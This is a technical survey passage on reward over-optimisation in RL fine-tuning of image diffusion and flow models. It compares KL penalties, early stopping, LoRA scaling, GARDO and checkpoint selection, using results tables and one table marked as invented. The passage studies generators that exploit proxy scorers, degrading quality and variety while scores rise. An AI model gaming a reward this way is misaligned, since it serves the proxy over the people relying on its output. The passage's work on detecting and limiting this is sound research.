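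The second part is primacy bias, a reinforcement learning network's tendency to overfit its earliest experiences. Ziyi Zhang and colleagues divided the critic's neurons into active ones and dormant ones, whose output is zero. They periodically reset some neurons to random starting values and compared ImageReward scores at the same LAION score. Resetting the active neurons reduced over-optimisation, while resetting the dormant ones made it worse. They infer that active neurons carry the bias and that dormant neurons protect against over-optimisation. Their final method, TDPO-R, resets the active neurons every 10 rounds.

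The evidence for primacy bias is indirect. Resetting all the neurons made over-optimisation worse, even though it also erases what the active ones learned early on. Ziyi Zhang and colleagues can explain this only by supposing that the loss of the dormant neurons outweighs the benefit of resetting the active ones. More importantly, DDPO and AlignProp have no critic, so a bias in the critic cannot explain why they over-optimise.

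A later comparison casts doubt on TDPO itself. *Explore or Converge?* (2026) trained seven reinforcement-learning methods until their LAION scores were close to 6.0 and then measured everything else. Its own method, SGPO, optimises the score only during the middle denoising steps and keeps the late steps close to the base model's output. The table shows four of the seven. A lower FID means a smaller distance from the reference images, apparently those of the base model, and a higher LPIPS means more variety:

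| Model | LAION score (optimised) | ImageReward | PickScore | FID | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 5.51 | 0.916 | 21.29 | – | 0.646 |
| DDPO | 6.00 | 0.897 | 20.99 | 95 | 0.601 |
| DPOK | 5.96 | 0.793 | 21.12 | 63 | 0.643 |
| TDPO | 6.07 | 0.676 | 21.31 | 101 | 0.517 |
| SGPO | 5.97 | 0.998 | 21.56 | 49 | 0.653 |

TDPO did best in its developers' tests but has the lowest ImageReward score and the least variety of the seven methods here. Each paper ranks its own method best, and rival methods may have been tuned less carefully in both.

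The table also shows that policy gradients can hack the reward early. DDPO had raised the LAION score by only half a point when ImageReward and PickScore fell below their starting values. As the distance view predicts, methods that stayed closer to the reference images generally kept higher ImageReward scores. DDPO, however, did better than its distance would suggest.

Early hacking seems to depend on the scorer. Sheng and colleagues also used DDPO, but optimised ImageReward or PickScore instead of the LAION predictor. Every held-out score rose in all six of their runs. In one run, ImageReward rose from 0.32 to 0.92, PickScore from 20.69 to 20.95 and the LAION score from 5.38 to 5.70. Scorers that take the prompt into account may be harder to exploit with modest training, or these runs may have stopped before hacking began.

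The sampler also affected the results in the same experiments. With the same scorer and algorithm, the ImageReward score reached 0.92 when training used 20% more noise than usual, but only 0.77 with 50% more.

Chae and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with both DDPO and AlignProp, using LoRA and the same prompts and scorers. To test whether more varied training images would help, they weakened the prompt's influence early in each run and gave extra weight to a random word. Both methods then needed about 20% fewer images to reach the same score, and both ended with higher scores on ImageReward, a held-out scorer. More varied images therefore helped whether or not the method used the scorer's gradient.

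Even in this comparison, the two families' training settings differed. AlignProp's learning rate was more than three times DDPO's, and it used a guidance scale of 7.5 instead of 5, which makes images follow the prompt more strongly. Either difference could affect how soon and how badly a model exploits its scorer.

None of these comparisons matches policy gradients and backpropagation for KL divergence from the base model. Matching the score is a poor substitute, because two generators with the same score can be at very different distances from the base model, as the example of the varied and identical paintings showed. Random changes may also increase the KL divergence under policy gradients, since most of each update is noise in the linear example. At the same KL divergence, policy gradients might then produce a lower score and less exploitation simply because they had optimised less effectively.

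## Whether KL penalties do more than stopping early

Many training methods subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the score, so that moving away from the base model lowers the objective. Early stopping is a simpler way to limit exploitation, in which the developer trains without a penalty, saves a checkpoint every few hundred steps and keeps one from before the images deteriorated. Penalised models often produce better-looking images at the end of training, but this may be only because they moved away from the base model more slowly. If so, an early checkpoint from the unpenalised run would be just as good and take less time to produce.

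### Separating the two effects

The numbers in this example are invented. Two runs train the same generator on the same scorer, one with a KL penalty and one without, and a held-out scorer rates every checkpoint.

| Step | No penalty: optimised score | No penalty: held-out score | Penalty: optimised score | Penalty: held-out score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 20.0 | 5.0 | 20.0 |
| 200 | 5.6 | 20.5 | 5.3 | 20.3 |
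| 400 | 6.1 | 20.8 | 5.6 | 20.6 |
| 600 | 6.5 | 20.9 | 5.9 | 20.9 |
| 800 | 6.8 | 20.7 | 6.1 | 21.1 |
| 1,000 | 7.0 | 20.1 | 6.3 | 21.2 |

Without the penalty, the held-out score peaks at step 600. If each held-out average has an error of about 0.1, step 400 may be just as good, and a cautious developer would keep it because it has had less optimisation. The model exploits the scorer between steps 600 and 1,000, where the optimised score rises by 0.5 while the held-out score falls by 0.8. Anyone who compared only the last checkpoint with the untrained model would miss this, because the held-out score ends at 20.1, still above the untrained model's 20.0.

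At step 1,000, the penalised run leads by 1.1 on the held-out score. Stopping the other run at its peak recovers 0.8 of that, so the penalty adds 0.3 beyond early stopping. The difference is also 0.3 when both runs have an optimised score of 6.1, where the held-out score is 21.1 with the penalty and 20.8 without it. If the penalty had only slowed training, the held-out scores would match at equal optimised scores, and the penalised run would just reach them later. Comparing the runs at the same step doesn't separate the effect of slower training from the penalty's other benefit.

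### How the penalty works

With a random sampler, both models draw the next image xₜ₋₁ from a Gaussian with the same spread σₜ. Let μ be the centre for the model in training and μ_ref the centre for the reference model, which is usually the base model. Because the spreads are equal, the constants cancel in the log of the ratio between the two densities:

ln(ratio) = (‖xₜ₋₁ − μ_ref‖² − ‖xₜ₋₁ − μ‖²) / 2σₜ²

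The KL divergence is the average of this over the trained model's own draws, which have the form μ + σₜε. The first squared length is then ‖μ − μ_ref‖² + 2σₜ ε·(μ − μ_ref) + σₜ²‖ε‖², and the second is σₜ²‖ε‖². The last terms cancel, the middle term averages to zero, and the divergence of the step is ‖μ − μ_ref‖²/2σₜ². Adding up the steps gives the penalty

β Σₜ ‖μ(xₜ) − μ_ref(xₜ)‖² / 2σₜ²

averaged over sampling runs of the trained model, with β as its weight.

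This sum bounds the KL divergence between the finished images. Both models start from the same distribution of noise, and the probability of a whole run is the product of its steps, so the sum is exactly the KL divergence between the two distributions of runs. That divergence splits into two parts:

KL of runs = KL of final images + average KL among runs that end in the same image

The second part cannot be negative, so the KL divergence of the final images is never more than the sum. *DPOK* proves this bound and uses the sum as its penalty. The weights affect the penalty by changing each step and by changing which noisy images the sampler visits. To save computation, DPOK's gradient includes only the first effect.

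For flow models, *Flow-GRPO* writes the same quantity in terms of the velocity v. A step of size Δ with noise level σ has the divergence

(Δ/2) [1/σ + σ(1 − t)/(2t)]² ‖v − v_ref‖²

Halfway through sampling, at t = 0.5, the squared bracket is about 3.2 for σ = 0.7 and 101 for σ = 0.1. The same difference in velocity adds 32 times as much to the sum at σ = 0.1, and this contribution grows without limit as σ approaches zero. With a deterministic sampler, any difference makes the sum infinite. The bound still holds but is uninformative, because the images themselves may hardly differ. For example, if one number in the finished image follows a standard normal distribution and the trained model shifts it by 0.01, the true divergence is 0.00005 nats.

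Flow-GRPO avoids the problem by training with 10 random steps. It then generates its sample images with 40 deterministic steps, so the bound applies to the training images but not strictly to those a user would get.

Clark and colleagues replace the KL penalty with the squared difference between the fine-tuned and base models' noise estimates at the last step. This difference is finite even with their deterministic sampler, but it no longer bounds how far the two models' images can diverge. The fine-tuned model could match the base model at the last step and still compose its pictures quite differently in the earlier ones.

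### A language-model result in favour of early stopping

The best-known evidence that a KL penalty adds nothing beyond early stopping comes from Gao and colleagues (2022). They ran PPO on language models with several penalty weights and plotted the gold score against the KL divergence from the initial model. All the runs followed the same curve, but with a stronger penalty the gold score levelled off at a smaller divergence. They concluded that the penalty's effect on the gold score was like that of early stopping.

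The penalty also widened the gap between the proxy score and the gold score, so the paper's other experiments did not use it. The gap may have widened because the penalty favours gaining as much proxy score as possible per nat of KL divergence, which should raise the proxy score at a given distance. In these experiments, the extra proxy score brought no gain in gold score.

PPO already limits how far each update can move from a recent version of the model. According to Gao and colleagues, this also slows the model's divergence from its initial version and seems to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit KL penalty, though they say they don't know why.

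### Image models at the same score

*DPOK* reported an early test on images in 2023, using a single prompt, "A green colored rabbit". The model trained on ImageReward with a KL penalty scored highly on both ImageReward and the LAION predictor. Without the penalty, some images had oversaturated colours and unnatural shapes. But DPOK compares only finished runs, so an earlier checkpoint of the unpenalised run might have looked fine. Black and colleagues' images from unpenalised DDPO still looked good after 20,000 queries, the number of images DPOK used for each prompt in its main comparison.

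*Flow-GRPO* tested the penalty on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with three rewards. The last three columns are averages on DrawBench, a set of varied prompts that played no part in training:

| Training reward | KL penalty | Score on the training task | LAION score | DeQA (image quality) | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | – | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| GenEval detector | no | 0.95 | 4.93 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
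| GenEval detector | yes | 0.95 | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Text accuracy | no | 0.93 | 5.13 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Text accuracy | yes | 0.92 | 5.32 | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | no | 23.41 | 6.15 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
| PickScore | yes | 23.31 | 5.92 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

With the detector, both runs ended with a score of 0.95, but image quality collapsed without the penalty and hardly changed with it. The paper concludes that a KL penalty is not equivalent to early stopping, though the penalised run needs more training to reach the same score. The table doesn't quite prove this, because the unpenalised run may have reached 0.95 well before it ended, and a checkpoint from then might have had much better images than the final one.

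That objection applies less to *dFlowGRPO* (2026). It trains discrete flow models, which build images from a fixed vocabulary of tokens, on the GenEval reward. The runs with and without a KL penalty had similar reward curves and both scored 0.93 after 3,300 steps, so the penalty had not slowed training much. The penalised model still did better on most of the held-out scorers.

The reward is probably a large part of why images behave differently from Gao and colleagues' language models. A detector checks objects, colours and positions, so it gives a sharp photograph and a smeared one the same score if both contain three dogs. The reward therefore doesn't stop training from ruining the texture, which random errors in the updates can easily do. The KL penalty discourages such changes even though they don't affect the score. In the earlier split of the KL divergence, it reduces the part that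 lies among images with equal scores. Gao and colleagues' proxy scored the whole answer, so it was more likely to reward the changes that lowered true quality. A penalty can reduce those changes only by giving up some of the proxy score.

The PickScore runs fit this explanation. PickScore reflects how an image looks, and without a penalty the quality scores stayed high. But the model lost variety, producing nearly identical pictures in a single style from different starting noise. The penalty prevented this.

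A KL penalty doesn't preserve all of the variety, however. Bhatnagar tested the public checkpoint that Flow-GRPO's developers trained on GenEval with a small penalty. The score used can be read as the number of clearly different images among 32 for the same prompt. The base model scored 4.86 at the guidance setting from which training started, and the fine-tuned model scored 3.08. Some of the lost variety was among correct images. On prompts where both models produced at least eight correct images, eight of them counted as 2.61 different images for the base model (at a higher guidance setting) and 2.19 for the fine-tuned model.

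Bhatnagar also tested a checkpoint that the same developers had trained without the penalty. The prompts were the 398 new ones described earlier, and an image had to pass both automatic judges:

| One image from | All prompts | Prompts with a position | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO with the penalty | 68.5% | 78.2% | 66.1% |
| Flow-GRPO without the penalty | 58.1% | 73.7% | 54.2% |

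The unpenalised checkpoint was no better than the best of 16 base images, which reached 58.8%. A second penalised run, by other developers, reached 69.6%. So the penalty may protect the ability the reward was meant to teach, as well as the look of the images. Bhatnagar warns that the two checkpoints may differ in other ways, such as the length of training, and so treats the result as an observation rather than a test of the penalty.

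He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, compared penalised and unpenalised runs with DiffusionNFT, a reinforcement-learning method that doesn't need the probability of each denoising step. The reward was again GenEval, and HPSv3 is a held-out preference scorer:

| Model | Steps | GenEval (optimised) | LAION score | ImageReward | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | – | 0.63 | 5.07 | 0.83 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
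| No penalty | 400 | 0.94 | 4.23 | 0.62 | 5.66 | 11.78 |
| Penalty, β = 0.04 | 400 | 0.72 | 4.87 | 1.14 | 11.51 | 13.87 |
| Penalty, β = 0.04 | 1,200 | 0.90 | 4.55 | 0.89 | 10.04 | 13.70 |

At step 400 the penalised run had better images but had also optimised far less, so the improvement could have come from the penalty or simply from less optimisation. At step 1,200 it was within four points of the unpenalised run on GenEval, and its HPSv3 score was still much higher, 10.04 compared with 5.66. Gaining those last four points is very unlikely to have done enough damage to explain a difference of that size.

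But a developer who uses a penalty still has to decide when to stop training, because every held-out score in the table also fell between steps 400 and 1,200 of the penalised run. The LAION score ended well below the base model's.

The evidence that a KL penalty does more than early stopping is therefore fairly strong for detector rewards but much weaker for learned preference scorers. For those scorers, the clearest benefit is more varied images, and none of these papers compares a penalised run with the best earlier checkpoint of an unpenalised one.

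### Scaling down the trained weights

Clark and colleagues compared early stopping, a KL penalty and LoRA scaling. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on HPSv2 with DRaFT-LV and checked the results with PickScore. For early stopping, they evaluated checkpoints saved during the run. For the KL penalty, they trained several models with different penalty weights. For LoRA scaling, they multiplied the trained matrices BA by a constant α below 1. LoRA scaling gave the best combination of HPSv2 and PickScore scores. Like early stopping, it needs only one training run, and the developer can choose α afterwards.

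By a rough calculation, shrinking the weights reduces the KL divergence by a larger fraction than the gain in score. If the change in the model's predictions is proportional to α, a small gain in score is roughly proportional to α too, but the KL divergence of each step is a squared difference, so it is proportional to α². At α = 0.75, the value Clark and colleagues used for a model trained on three scorers together, about 75% of the gain and 56% of the divergence remain.

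If training moved BA in a straight line, each earlier checkpoint would be a scaled copy of the final one, and early stopping would do just as well as scaling. The advantage of scaling must therefore come from the path being curved. Perhaps later training still taught the model something that also raises PickScore, and shrinking the weights kept some of it while reducing over-optimisation.

This comparison is less fair to the KL penalty than it looks. The penalty covered only the last denoising step, and summing it over all the steps of a random sampler might have worked better. All the runs also used weight decay, which pulls the LoRA matrices towards zero and thus the model towards its base. Even the runs meant to have no penalty therefore had a weak one. PickScore may also share some of HPSv2's errors.

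Annealed Importance Guidance also works after training, but it divides the sampling run between the two models. In outline, the sampler mixes their noise estimates,

ε = (1 − γₜ) ε_base + γₜ ε_tuned

with γₜ rising from 0 at the noisiest step to 1 at the last. The base model then settles the composition, which preserves much of the variety, and the fine-tuned model finishes the picture. Barceló and colleagues' finding that the early steps drive the collapse of faces under DDPO supports this design. One cost is that mixing needs a call to both networks at each step.

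Handing the early steps back to the base model also loses whatever the fine-tuned model had learned about them. Clark and colleagues used their LoRA weights for only part of the sampling run and found that both the early and late steps mattered for the improvement. For a model trained to put one object left of another, using the base model for the early steps could undo most of the benefit. LoRA scaling doesn't single out the early steps, but it weakens good and bad changes alike.

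### Penalising only suspicious images

He and colleagues argue that an ordinary penalty is wasteful because it also holds back images whose high scores are deserved. GARDO, their method, penalises only images that the training scorer rates suspiciously highly compared with two other scorers, ImageReward and the LAION predictor. For each scorer it computes the share of the batch that an image beats, and defines

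uncertainty = share beaten on the training score − average share beaten on the other two

If an image beats 90% of the batch on text accuracy but only 20% and 30% on the other two scorers, its uncertainty is 0.65. The penalty applies to about 10% of images, those with the highest uncertainty. This share grows by a tenth when the average uncertainty rises above its recent range and shrinks by a tenth when the average falls below that range.

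GARDO also replaces the reference model with the current one whenever the KL term passes a threshold, or after 100 steps at the latest. It stops dividing the advantages by their standard deviation, to avoid inflating small differences. To preserve variety, it multiplies each positive advantage by the image's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group, measured with features from another vision network. (Clark and colleagues had tried adding a reward for dissimilar images instead. With a large weight it increased variety, but it lowered the aesthetic score and made the images overly stylised.)

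These are the results after 2,000 steps of GRPO on the GenEval reward:

| Method | GenEval (optimised) | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
| GRPO, no penalty, no division | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.91 |
| GRPO, β = 0.01, no division | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without the diversity factor | 0.95 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
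| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

GARDO matches the unpenalised runs in both score and training time, so its better images can't be the result of less optimisation. However, HPSv3 fell slightly below the base model's level with GARDO, while the ordinary penalty kept it above. The ordinary penalty was stricter here than its small β suggests. GenEval rewards lie between 0 and 1, so their standard deviation is at most 0.5, and not dividing by it at least halves the reward term while the penalty stays the same.

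In a counting experiment by He and colleagues, a strict KL penalty limited how well models generalised. They trained models to draw one to nine objects and then asked for ten, which the base model managed 1% of the time. The trained model succeeded 9% of the time with β = 0.04, 27% with β = 0.01 and 28% with no penalty. GARDO reached 38%. Removing the β = 0.01 penalty raised accuracy on the training counts from 56% to 77%, but that gain hardly carried over to ten objects.

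GARDO warrants caution for two reasons. First, a run of 2,000 steps replaces the reference model at least about 20 times, and each replacement lets the generator move further, so the penalty limits how fast the model changes but not how far it ends up from the base model. Second, the gate depends on scorers with known weaknesses, such as the LAION predictor's failure to detect broken objects, and an image gets no penalty if both auxiliary scorers miss its faults.

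### Training on data, and limiting each update

Data-regularised training keeps the generator close to a collection of images, for instance by continuing to train it on captioned images while it learns from the scorer. The usual penalty, KL(p ‖ q), is an average over images from the trained model p. Data regularisation corresponds to the opposite direction, KL(q ‖ p), which ordinary training on images from the base model q reduces. This divergence is an average over the base model's images, and it becomes large when the trained model can no longer produce them. Data regularisation works with any sampler, since it needs only noised images and the usual denoising loss.

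The two directions protect against different failures. In the earlier case, a one-in-a-million exploit comes to fill half of a model's output. If the other half is distributed as before, KL(p ‖ q) is at least 6.2 nats, but KL(q ‖ p) is at most ln 2, or 0.69, because every old image is still at least half as likely as it was. KL(q ‖ p) is infinite for a model that draws only a single picture. Data regularisation should therefore preserve variety well but be poor at keeping out rare exploits. In practice it may do more than this suggests, since the generator uses the same weights for both tasks. When Yinan Zhang and colleagues removed the captioned images from training, their generator's pictures became grainy.

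*DPOK* tried related penalties in supervised training on 20,000 images from the base model, weighted by their rewards. One version adds a constant to every weight, so that low-scoring images still count. The other penalises differences between the fine-tuned and base models' predictions on noised versions of those images, and it gave better-looking results. It raised the aesthetic score compared with supervised training alone, but generally lowered the ImageReward score.

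GRPO-style training also limits updates by clipping, which is easy to confuse with the KL penalty. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) distinguishes the KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its starting point, from clipping, which only limits ρ, the ratio of new to old probability for each step. If each batch is used for only one update, ρ is exactly 1 and clipping has no effect.

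According to *GRPO-Guard*, clipping can still fail in flow models when each batch is used for several updates. For a Gaussian step, the average of log ρ is the negative of the KL divergence between the old step and the new one, so most ratios fall below 1, by amounts that vary between steps. Suppose the clipping limits are 0.9999 and 1.0001 and the ratios at some step cluster around 0.9997. An image with a positive advantage should stop affecting the update once its ratio passes 1.0001, but the ratio rarely gets that high, so clipping rarely limits these updates. GRPO-Guard recentres and rescales the ratios at each step so that the limits apply as intended, and evens out the size of the updates across steps. This reduces the need for a strong KL penalty but does not limit total drift.

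### Choosing where to stop

The ideal checkpoint is the last one before raising the proxy reward starts to lower the true reward, which is where over-optimisation begins by Aouad and colleagues' definition. Nobody can measure the true reward directly, so developers have to use a substitute.

The simplest way to decide when to stop training is to look at sample images and stop when they begin to deteriorate. This works for garish colours or obvious noise but is much less reliable for occasional faults. If 5% of images have a broken limb, a set of 20 has a 36% chance of containing none of them. A developer who views one image per prompt also won't notice when different starting noise begins to produce the same picture. Gradual changes in style are hard to see from one checkpoint to the next.

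A held-out scorer can rate thousands of images at every checkpoint, as in the invented example. It fails when it shares the training scorer's errors or doesn't measure the kind of damage that occurs. In Flow-GRPO's unpenalised PickScore run, the LAION score, DeQA and ImageReward all ended higher than for the base model, even though the outputs had collapsed into one style. A measure of variety would have detected this collapse, so it makes sense to track one alongside the held-out scores.

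Choosing the checkpoint with the highest held-out score is also a mild form of best-of-N. If 20 checkpoints are equally good and each average score has an independent error of 0.1, the chosen checkpoint will appear about 0.19 better than it is. Scoring it again on new prompts and new noise removes this bias. Using the same held-out scorer to tune β, the learning rate and the stopping point across many runs gradually turns it into a second training scorer.

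Human judges avoid the scorers' shared mistakes, but their judgements are expensive and imprecise. In the second of Bhatnagar's human checks, people judged one pair of images for each of 398 prompts, and the 95% interval for the difference between the two methods ran from 2.0 to 11.1 percentage points. Neighbouring checkpoints will often differ by less than that. A reasonable compromise is to use automatic scores to narrow the choice to two or three checkpoints, then have people compare those, with several images per prompt side by side so that a loss of variety is visible. Even then, a single stopping point has to work for every prompt. Flow-GRPO still showed occasional reward hacking on certain prompts with the KL penalty in place, and an average over all prompts can easily hide it.
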